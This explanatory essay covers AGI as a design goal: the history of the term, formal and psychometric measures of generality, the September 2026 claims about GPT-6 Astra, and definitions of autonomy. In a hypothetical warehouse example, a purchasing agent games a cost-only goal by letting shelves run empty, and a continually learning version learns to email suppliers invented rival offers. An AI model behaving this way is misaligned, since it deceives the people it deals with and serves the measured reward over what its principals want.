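# Artificial general intelligence as a design target: autonomous, self-learning agents and what the goal implies for risk

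## Narrow systems, agents and the origin of the AGI goal

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) system that performs at about human level or better across most intellectual tasks. Most AI systems of the past half-century were built to do one job, such as playing chess, reading handwritten postcodes or flagging suspicious card payments. Several companies are now openly trying to build AGI, and in September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested that its new model Astra might already be AGI or come close to it. The meaning of the term has shifted over time. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

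Many people who aim to build AGI picture a broadly capable agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal by acting and not only by answering questions. They expect it to work with little supervision and to keep improving from the results of its actions. People disagree about whether the definition of AGI should include this independence.

### Training, use and the agent loop

Most current AI systems contain a trained model. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets them. Suppose a company wants to predict how many boxes of printer paper its warehouse will ship next week. Engineers collect data from past weeks, including the number of boxes shipped. For each week, they give the model information that was available beforehand (recent sales, the season, the price), compare its prediction with the actual number, and shift each parameter slightly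 in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this many thousands of times. Then they test the model on weeks they held back from training, freeze the parameters and start using the model.

In use, the model computes outputs from new inputs, but its parameters do not change. If a forecasting model makes a large error in December, the error does not affect its later forecasts unless someone trains it again. Most chatbots also have fixed parameters during use. A chatbot can refer to something a user typed ten minutes ago because the surrounding software includes the earlier conversation in its input. This separation between training and use matters for safety because the model that runs after release has the same parameters as the one engineers tested.

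A forecaster only produces a number, while an agent works in a loop. It observes its surroundings, chooses an action and observes again, and what it observes next depends partly on what it did. A thermostat is about the simplest example. It reads the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and then reads a temperature that its switching has changed. The rule by which an agent chooses is its policy, often written π(a | h), the probability of taking action a after the history h of everything observed and done so far. The thermostat's policy is a single line written by an engineer.

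For harder problems nobody can write the policy down, so engineers let training find it. In reinforcement learning, the main method for this, the agent receives a number called the reward after each action, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total

E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count against earlier ones. For a chess program the reward can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move in between. Nobody shows the program the right move. It plays, and the games it plays become the data from which training works out which moves tend to lead to wins. This is self-learning in its plainest form. It need not go on forever: engineers can freeze a policy at release just as they freeze a forecaster. And the reward is only ever what the designer managed to measure, which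 is no difficulty in chess, where winning is the whole point, but becomes one almost everywhere else.

### What makes a system narrow

A system is narrow when its designer fixes the task, the inputs and the test of success in advance. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is an example. Its engineers knew before they wrote any code that it would take in a board position, output a legal move and succeed if it won the game.

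A narrow system can be very capable, and it can also be an agent. A pocket calculator is superhuman, as Musser points out, and about as narrow as a device can be. Deep Blue was an agent by the definition above, since it chose its own moves and then faced the positions they produced. Narrow systems often perform well because they are specialised. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, an early design paper for a general system, Voss (2002) conceded that, all other things being equal, Deep Blue would not have become champion had its builders also designed it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose illness. The concession carries some weight because Voss was arguing for generality.

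### How the general aim was lost and recovered

The founders of the field aimed beyond narrow systems. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month, ten-person study of the conjecture that a machine can in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. They wanted machines that use language, form abstractions, solve problems "now reserved for humans, and improve themselves". Self-improvement is one of the seven topics they listed, and they wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably engage in it. None of the seven topics is about acting without supervision.

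One early attempt was the General Problem Solver, a program that broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could deal with each one. According to Pennachin and Goertzel in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, it solved the Towers of Hanoi and puzzles like DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a digit. It did not learn, and its rigid method limited the problems it could handle. In the mid-1980s, Doug Lenat began Cyc, a project in which trained staff were to enter all of human common sense as logical statements. This was an enormous job, and Pennachin and Goertzel judge that Cyc soon drifted away from general intelligence towards a useful but specialised product.

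Meanwhile, funders had been pressing for results they could apply, and specialised programs delivered them. The commercial success of the 1980s was the expert system, which stores a specialist's knowledge explicitly and applies it to cases. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes the middle range of such systems as "sharply focused on a single task". *Eye on the Prize* (Nilsson, 1995) describes a major shift from general-purpose programs to "performance programs" competent in one area of expertise. Nilsson thought this trend was about to reverse, and that new general programs would use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do.

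Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase", and he and Pennachin complained that colleagues treated the project like an attempt at perpetual motion. The name AGI came from this small, embattled group. Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that in about 2002 he was editing a book with Pennachin under the working title "Real AI", which he feared was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but preferred it to "strong AI", the phrase that the futurist Ray Kurzweil used. "Strong AI" implies that all other AI is weak, which seemed disrespectful to the builders of systems like Deep Blue, and philosophers already used the phrase for a claim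 about whether machines have minds. The web edition of Voss's essay, dated August 2002, is consistent with this account. It announces a forthcoming book called *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, which combines the old title and the new one. Springer published the book, by Goertzel's dating, in 2005 as *Artificial General Intelligence*.

Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud had used the term before him in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper on future arms races. Gubrud used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. His examples include organising a mine or a factory and planning a battle.

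These early definitions have little in common beyond breadth. Gubrud meant a replacement for human labour, and he excluded consciousness and any other ability that the job did not require. He worried about a war machine that would be too obedient, one that leaders could order into action "without delay or resistance". Pennachin and Goertzel defined AGI as a system that solves complex problems in many domains and "controls itself autonomously", with thoughts, worries and feelings of its own. Voss thought that a generally intelligent system is distinguished by its ability to acquire knowledge and skills, however little it starts with. Two of the three definitions therefore made the autonomous, self-learning agent part of the goal, and OpenAI's charter later included autonomy in its definition as well.

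The revival spread slowly. In his online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence*, Pei Wang lists several optimistic books published between 2005 and 2007 and several related meetings, and judges that general-purpose systems had become "less taboo (though still far from popular)" as a topic. Researchers still had no agreed definition of AGI. Wang and Goertzel, introducing a later collection of papers, treat its precise meaning as one of the questions that the field exists to study. Researchers have since tried to answer that question with formal and psychometric definitions.

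### What it means for AGI to be a design target

A design target is a property that engineers try to build in. An airliner's range is a design target, while its noise is mostly a by-product of the engines. The AGI researchers of the 2000s wanted general intelligence to be a design target, and they disagreed with the rest of the field about whether it could be achieved any other way. Much work on narrow AI rested on the assumption that solutions to separate problems would eventually add up to general intelligence. Pennachin and Goertzel thought this less true than people commonly believed, because the best way to build one piece of a mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole.

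Voss's paper shows how aiming at generality changes a system's design. He listed a dozen ways his design departed from ordinary practice. The system was to acquire its knowledge instead of starting from a loaded database. It was to learn continuously by interacting with its environment, whereas other systems learned in one batch and then stopped, and it was to select its own inputs. When people pick and format the data beforehand, Voss argued, part of the intelligence "resides in the human, not the software", and a system without control over its inputs will either be overwhelmed by irrelevant detail or miss what it needs. In a second phase, the system would come to understand its own design well enough to improve it deliberately. On this argument, a machine needs autonomy and self-learning to become general, because nobody can prepare the data for a task that nobody has foreseen.

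That argument has merit, but the next two decades of AI development counted against it. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn from huge text collections that people have gathered and filtered. They do most of that learning before release, and their basic training task is to predict the next word in a passage. None of this resembles Voss's plan. Yet the models can translate, write code and answer questions about law, none of which is specified in the training task. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president whom Musser interviewed, attributes this to the task itself, because predicting text well takes a good deal of knowledge about the world, so mastering language opens the way to everything else. He and Peter Norvig argued on those grounds in 2023 that AGI was already here. Joscha Bach, one of the AGI pioneers, disagrees. He told Musser that a truly intelligent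 system would not need to take in the entire internet to get there. Whether or not the breadth of these models qualifies them as AGI, they acquired it without autonomy or learning after release, and through training that did not aim at it directly. Pennachin and Goertzel had allowed for this possibility. They wrote that none of the approaches in their book had been "terribly successful yet" and that AGI might arrive by quite unrelated methods.

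After language models turned out to have broad abilities, companies began to train for breadth deliberately and to add tools and memory so that the models could act. Generality is now a design target again, and so is autonomy. The change matters for safety because engineers who aim at a property have at least a rough description of it and can test whether they have achieved it, whereas someone has to notice an unplanned property before anyone can test for it.

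### One warehouse, four purchasing systems

The company with the printer paper can buy its stock with the help of four different systems.

The first is the forecaster described above. It predicts next week's demand for each item, and a human buyer uses the forecasts to decide every order. Even this version has a small effect on the world. If a forecast is too low, the buyer orders too little, the shelf runs empty, and that week's recorded shipments are low too.

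The second version places the orders itself, by a fixed rule. Say the forecast is 40 boxes a week, delivery takes two weeks and the company wants 30 boxes in reserve. The reorder point is then 2 × 40 + 30 = 110. When stock, including boxes already on order, falls to 110 or below, the system orders enough to bring it back to 200, so at 95 boxes it orders 105. The system is still narrow, even though it is an agent with a good deal of autonomy, since no one approves the individual orders.

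The third version is a general agent. Its core is a language model inside a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The company tells the agent to keep purchasing costs down and allows it to use email, sign contracts and write code. The agent might haggle with the paper supplier, find a new one abroad, commit the company to a two-year contract or rewrite the stock database to compare prices. It might also cut costs by letting the shelves run empty, since the company told it only to keep costs down.

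The fourth version is the same agent, except that training continues after release. Every month the company's software adjusts the model's parameters, using the money its decisions saved as the reward. If emails that invent a rival offer tend to win discounts, the agent will send more of them, even if nobody at the company thought of the trick.

| Version | Task | Possible actions | Test of success | Policy after release |
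|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forecaster | Known: predict demand | None; a buyer acts on the number | Known: forecast error | No policy; the model stays fixed |
| 2. Forecaster with ordering rule | Known: keep items in stock | Known: orders by formula | Known: empty shelves and storage costs | Known and fixed |
| 3. General agent | Only the instruction is known; the agent works out the tasks | The tools are known, most of their uses are not | Partly known: costs are measurable, acceptable ways of cutting them are not written down | Parameters fixed, behaviour in new situations uncertain |
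| 4. General agent that keeps learning | As in version 3 | As in version 3, and new uses can appear with learning | As in version 3 | Unknown: it changes with results |

Version 4 differs from version 3 only in its learning, but version 3 both covers a wider range of tasks than version 2 and makes many more decisions itself. A new danger in version 3 could therefore come from its generality, its autonomy or the two together.

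## Generality: what an AGI would have to be able to do

The third purchasing system in the paper company's warehouse was general in the sense that nobody had fixed its tasks in advance. To count as AGI, it would have to handle enough tasks well enough, and researchers have proposed several ways to measure this. One adds up the reward an agent could earn in every possible environment, another measures how efficiently a system learns, and others compare a system's results with those of human adults. A system can do well on one measure and badly on another, which explains much of the disagreement in September 2026, when two technology executives announced that AGI had arrived.

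### Reward in every possible environment

The most ambitious definition comes partly from Shane Legg, who had also suggested the name AGI. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collects informal definitions of human intelligence, condenses them into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expresses that ability as a formula.

An environment, in their sense, is anything that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed (0, 1 or 2) and wins a dollar if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess 1, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a more intelligent player notices and changes its guess. The rewards define the goal, so a tester can give the agent a new goal just by changing the environment.

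The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

and the symbols mean the following.

- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the score, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.
- π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions.
- μ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
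- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. An irregular string of the same length almost never has a short program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

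There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all be weighted equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests already rely on this principle. When asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

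Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. A specialist earns the full reward in the simplest one and nothing in the other two, while a generalist earns 60% of the full reward in each.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
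| Weighted total | | | 0.5 | 0.525 |

The generalist scores only slightly higher than the specialist because the specialist happens to have mastered the environment with the largest weight. A specialist in C would score 0.125.

Real specialists fare much worse than that. Chess takes far more than three bits to describe, so even perfect play adds little to the total, and Deep Blue scores next to nothing in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learning program that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action. Nine times out of ten the program picks the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it finds some pattern to exploit in almost every environment. Legg and Hutter are less sure about people. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, so they allow that a person might not score much higher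 than some learning algorithms.

### AIXI, and why the score depends on a language

Hutter had earlier worked out which agent would get the highest possible score, and called it AIXI. At each turn, AIXI considers every environment in E and weights it by its simplicity and by how well it accounts for the history so far. It then works through every possible future, averages the rewards over the weighted environments, and takes the action with the highest expected total. When the next observation comes in, environments that made it unlikely lose weight, and AIXI repeats the calculation. AIXI doesn't need to be told its task, because it infers the task from the rewards.

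No computer can run AIXI. Finding K means finding the shortest program that produces a given description. Trying all programs in order of length doesn't work, because some run forever and no general method can tell those apart from programs that are merely slow. Even if K were known, Legg and Hutter write, computing the expected rewards accurately would be practically infeasible. For the same reasons, nobody can compute the exact score of any real system, although the score is exactly defined. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness tried to build a practical test by approximating the score.

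A deeper difficulty is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, which in this theory is a choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The choice usually hardly matters, because a translation program of fixed length can convert one language into another, so complexities change by at most a constant. But that constant can greatly change an environment's weight. Adding ten bits to a million-bit description barely changes its length, yet it divides the environment's weight by 1,024.

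In the three-environment example, a different language might still need 1 bit for A but 4 for B and 5 for C. The weights would then be 1/2, 1/16 and 1/32. The specialist would still score 0.5, but the generalist would fall to about 0.36, reversing their order even though neither agent's behaviour had changed.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that there is almost no limit to how much the choice of language can change an agent's score. They use an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to the maximum reward forever ("heaven") or to no reward ever again ("hell"). For any given AIXI, they pick a language that puts almost all the weight on an environment where that AIXI's first move sends it to hell. That AIXI then scores close to 0, while other agents score close to 1. A related construction gives, for any computable policy,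 even "do nothing", a language in which it scores very close to the maximum. They conclude that the measure is entirely subjective without some independent reason to prefer one language. Hutter is an author of both papers.

A defender can reply that nobody would choose such a language except to rig the result. Leike and Hutter agree that their languages are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translation into some standard language doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard. Other critics object to the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter's measure is therefore most useful for defining generality at the limit. It ranks very simple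 agents sensibly under any language that was not chosen to spoil the ranking, but it cannot determine whether a particular language model is general enough to be AGI.

### How efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that developers can reach any level of skill at a single task by building in knowledge or supplying endless practice. High skill at a task is therefore weak evidence of intelligence. Chollet would instead judge a system by how much skill it gains relative to the knowledge it started with and the experience it has had.

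His formula averages over a chosen set of tasks. Leaving aside the average over different courses of training, each task contributes

value × skill × GD / (P + E)

Here value is the importance the tester gives the task, and skill is the level of performance that counts as solving it. GD, the generalisation difficulty, ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when the solution that works in the test differs a lot from anything the system could take directly from its training examples and built-in knowledge. P, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system contained before training. E, for experience, is the amount of new and relevant information it received during training, on the same scale.

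Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task. The task's value and the skill reached are both 1, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.4. The first system began with priors of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.1, so it scores 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 2. The second began with priors of 0.5 and needed experience of 0.3, so it scores 0.4 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.5. By this measure, the first system is four times as intelligent as the second.

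Chollet defines GD, P and E through the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter define complexity, so nobody can compute them exactly either. He offers the formula as a guide for building tests, not as the one true definition. His test, ARC, consists of small visual puzzles, each with a different rule. He thinks a fair test should assume only the knowledge people are born with, which on the theory he follows covers objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. It should not rely on language or anything people learn at school.

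He also departs from Legg and Hutter on simplicity. Imagine a program that has to label points on a line, and has seen that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". A very short rule, "true if above zero", fits both. Now comes −0.1, and the right label is "true". The short rule fails, whereas a longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Chollet's moral is that the simplest rule for the past throws away information that might be needed later, and that being ready for surprises takes extra space. (Legg and Hutter could answer that AIXI does not bet everything on the simplest hypothesis. It keeps all the ones that fit.)

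The larger disagreement is about scope. Legg and Hutter wanted a single scale of intelligence for people, machines and anything else. Chollet thinks no such scale makes sense, because every intelligence is specialised. People, for example, navigate very well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. He calls it "conceptually unsound" to aim at general intelligence in an absolute sense, and proposes measuring systems over the range of tasks that matter to humans.

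Chollet's definition separates the "intelligent system", which produces skills, from the "skill program", which applies one. When engineers train a network to play a game and then freeze its parameters, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the network is just a skill program. A language model is harder to classify because, although its parameters are also frozen, it can often pick up a new pattern from a few examples in its input.

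Intelligence may also involve more than learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. A young child, an example Legg and Hutter had already raised, learns faster than an adult but makes mistakes that no adult would make, so the adult would probably be the better hire for the warehouse.

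### Comparison with human adults

The remaining definitions compare systems with people. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify systems by performance, meaning how a system compares with humans at a task, and by generality. They define generality, as quoted in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". They consider only what a system can do, not how it does it. They do not require a body, and they rate autonomy on a separate scale.

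Above Emerging, the lowest level of AI, the thresholds are percentiles of skilled adults. A Competent system reaches the 50th percentile, an Expert the 90th and a Virtuoso the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. Narrow systems reached the top levels long ago. The version of the grid in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) rates Deep Blue as Virtuoso, and both the modern chess program Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as Superhuman. A Competent AGI, however, has to reach the 50th percentile across most tasks, and the language models of about 2024 were only Emerging AGI.

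The grid's obvious weakness is that it has only two columns, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel discuss the grid in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object to treating generality as all or nothing and propose five degrees of it, based on how many kinds of task an agent has mastered. That seems right, since a system that can do all the office work in a company but nothing else fits neither column well. But adding columns would not settle which tasks to count, and "most tasks" has no meaning without a list.

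In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define an AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divide that standard into ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability is worth ten points, and a system with 100 points is an AGI. They scored two of OpenAI's models on this scale.

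| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

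The total scores rose quickly in two years, but the score for memory storage did not change. Memory storage is the ability to learn and retain new information, such as a user's correction or the plot of a film. A high total can hide this gap, since a system with full marks in the other nine abilities would score 90% even if it could not remember anything it was told last week.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different way of adding up. Take two abilities with scores of 90 and 10. Their ordinary average is 50, the same as for a system that scores 50 on both. The geometric mean (multiply the scores and take the square root) is 30, and the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores harder still, is 18. For the balanced system all three are 50. These averages belong to one family,

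M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

where the s are the scores, n is how many there are and p sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. With p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, with p = −1 the harmonic mean, and as p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean. Fourati averages M(p) over the whole range from −1 to 1. GPT-4 then gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%.

A zero on any component should make the geometric mean zero, but Fourati reports 16% for GPT-5 because he replaces zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formula stable. This makes little difference to his final aggregate, which would fall from 24% to about 22% with a true zero. Whether the stricter average is the right one matters more. Fourati argues that a missing ability holds back the rest, as a bottleneck does in an engineered system. He also notes that 24% is closer than the ordinary average to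 GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a later set of Chollet's puzzles (10% to 18%, depending on the version). The bottleneck argument is plausible, but the numerical match is weak support for it because percentages on unrelated tests have no common scale.

Both scores are based on a theory about people, in whom the abilities tend to be correlated. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" as a name for that correlation, not for the number of things a person can do. When he looked for the same pattern in 19 language models across five benchmarks, a single underlying factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 60% in typical human tests. But he stresses that newer models tend to be better at everything and that all of them learn from overlapping text, so the factor may largely reflect the passage of time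 rather than general intelligence. On a set of four benchmarks, the factor's share of the variation dropped from 92% for models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024, when companies began to train models specially for reasoning. The last group contained only four models, so the drop is no more than a hint that machine abilities may be becoming less correlated.

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which adds to its 2023 grid a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match. According to the paper, earlier efforts do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance. These comparisons matter for any claim about "human level", since a test score of 60% means little unless we know what people score on the same test.

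### Which definitions require an agent

Legg and Hutter's definition applies only to agents. They considered whether something could be intelligent without any goal, but set the idea aside because nobody could observe or use such intelligence. Their notion of an agent requires fairly little. In the coin game, the player's guess has no effect on the coins, so a pure forecaster could play it well. But the definition also covers environments where actions have consequences. In one example, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide gets a small reward for resting and none for climbing, but climbing brings a much larger reward on the next turn. To do well, the agent has to give up reward now for more later. A high universal intelligence score therefore requires planning and acting in pursuit of reward across a vast range of situations.

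The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues does not require autonomy. In their tests a person poses the tasks and the system responds. Their list of abilities includes planning, but the system only has to devise a sequence of actions, not carry it out. A program that only responded to requests could in principle score 100% and count as an AGI. It would still have to keep learning, because the definition includes the capability to "continually learn new information", on which both GPT models scored zero. Chollet's definition goes further towards self-learning, because his intelligent system improves from feedback on its own responses, but it does not require unsupervised action in the world either.

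This difference affects the arguments about risk. Arguments that infer a danger from the nature of a reward-seeking agent are about AGI in Legg and Hutter's sense. They do not apply to a system that has a well-educated adult's abilities but no goals to pursue, unless there is some further reason to think that one kind of system leads to the other.

### A calculator, GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra

Three familiar machines show how far apart the definitions are.

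| Definition | Pocket calculator | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Very low | No exact value can be computed | No exact value can be computed |
| Chollet | Zero | Unclear: much skill after a vast amount of training | Strong evidence, from one kind of puzzle |
| *Levels of AGI* | Superhuman but narrow, if it is AI at all | Emerging AGI | Depends on comparison with skilled adults across most tasks |
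| Hendrycks and colleagues | A few per cent at most | 27% | At most 90% if it cannot store new memories |

A calculator is not an AGI under any of the four definitions. Chollet's formula gives it zero for arithmetic. The calculator is built with the whole solution, so nothing remains to generalise, and both GD and the product are 0. On the test of Hendrycks and colleagues, arithmetic is one of five parts of mathematics, and it includes word problems that a calculator cannot read.

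The definitions begin to diverge with GPT-4, an early model by the standards of 2026. It is plainly broader than Deep Blue, and it falls on the lowest rung of the grid's general column. It is much harder to judge by Chollet's definition, because one would need to know how much of its skill was already present, in some form, in its training text.

There is more evidence about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, but less agreement. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gathers the published results, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Some of these figures are impressive, but they are shares of tasks completed rather than percentiles of skilled adults, so they do not place Astra on the grid. The most relevant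 evidence for Chollet's definition is ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version of his test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the higher figure.

### The claims of September 2026

After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already spoken of the beginning of "the AGI era" and said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 10 September, AGI Society, which is linked to the field's conference and journal, pointed out that neither had named a definition or a test, so it compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades.

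No test of AGI is generally accepted. The oldest candidate is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a human in typed conversation. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, people for decades considered this nearly impossible and a strong sign of AGI. Nilsson's employment test is whether machines can do the jobs that people are paid to do. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage recently proposed ten very different tasks, of which a system should complete at least eight. Marcus pointed to these tasks in his reply to Huang.

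The comparison shows that the evidence was patchy. For the imitation game, it cites results from earlier GPT models rather than Astra, and some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence had not been tested on Astra. The society also warned against crediting one system with the achievements of another. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, and said that a more capable internal model had produced the proof while Astra helped to formalise and verify it. Even if the proof holds up, it is evidence of what the two systems can do together, whereas the claim was about Astra.

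ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, did not endorse the claim either. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* quotes ARC Prize as calling Astra "meaningful progress towards generalisation" but saying "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Walsh, one of the experts in the same article, said that the test measures the ability to adapt to new problems and leaves out many other aspects of AGI. He doubted there would ever be a single test for AGI, because of the word "general".

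Better evidence would settle part of this dispute, but probably not all of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) checks a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against several families of definition. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Psychometric and learning-based definitions did not, and an economic definition gave no verdict without evidence that machines were replacing labour. The sources date from 2024 and 2025, before Astra, so the individual verdicts may be out of date, and Aguilera Briones did all the scoring himself. His explanation of the pattern, which does not depend on those verdicts, is that a phrase like "better than the average human" leaves open which humans, which tasks and what conditions, and the answer depends largely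 on how these are specified.

*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a report by the consultancy Forrester, agrees with Huang that AGI has arrived, but it sets a low bar. Its first stage, "competent AGI", is a system that works within a specific domain under close supervision. Morris and colleagues use "Competent" for a system that matches the median skilled adult across most tasks.

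## Autonomy: acting without step-by-step instruction

Definitions of AGI differ in how much independence they require, partly because "autonomy" can mean working without supervision, choosing the means to a goal, choosing the goal itself, or having permission to act without asking. The fixed ordering rule in the paper company's warehouse, for example, can run for months without supervision, but an engineer chose its goal and method.

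### Early definitions of an autonomous agent

In 1995 the computer scientist Pattie Maes defined autonomous agents as computational systems that inhabit a complex, changing environment, sense it and act in it autonomously, and so achieve the goals or tasks they were designed for. Under this definition, an agent chooses its own actions to achieve goals set by its designer.

Two years later Stan Franklin and Art Graesser reviewed the competing definitions and proposed their own. In their definition, quoted in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, an autonomous agent runs the usual loop of observing and acting, but "in pursuit of its own agenda". Someone else can set that agenda. Franklin and Graesser's range of agents has humans and some animals at the high end and a thermostat at the low end, and a thermostat's agenda is the temperature a person has set.

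In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders treated an agent as a system that moves between states according to rules, and set three criteria. The system is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other. It is autonomous if it can change its state without the environment directly causing the change. It is adaptable if its interactions can change the rules themselves. An ordinary thermostat is interactive, because it warms the room and the warmth switches it off. If it also has an internal clock that lowers the target temperature every night at eleven, it is autonomous too. If it learns from the household's habits when to lower the temperature, it is also adaptable.

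Floridi and Sanders added that the verdict depends on which features of the system an observer considers. Someone who watches only the learning thermostat's behaviour sees its rules change, while an engineer who reads the code sees one fixed rule that updates some stored numbers.

The three criteria reappear in later accounts of AI. *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (King, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) describes AI as a growing resource of "interactive, autonomous, and self-learning agency", with self-learning in place of adaptability, and then cites Floridi and Sanders on artificial agents. Floridi co-wrote both papers.

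Other writers treat learning as part of autonomy. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) quote Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, in which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than on its own perceptions and learning. By that standard Deep Blue had little autonomy, although nobody told it which moves to make. It seems better to treat autonomy and learning as separate properties, because a system can easily have one without the other. The warehouse's ordering rule acts alone but learns nothing, while a program could learn from every order it proposes even if a buyer has to approve each one.

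### Supervision, means, goals and permission

In robotics, autonomy usually means working without supervision. Chan and colleagues quote George Bekey, who defines it as operating for a long period without a human operator. Many factory robots do this, and Chan and colleagues call them autonomous but say they lack agency, because they work only within the factory and affect only the product they are making.

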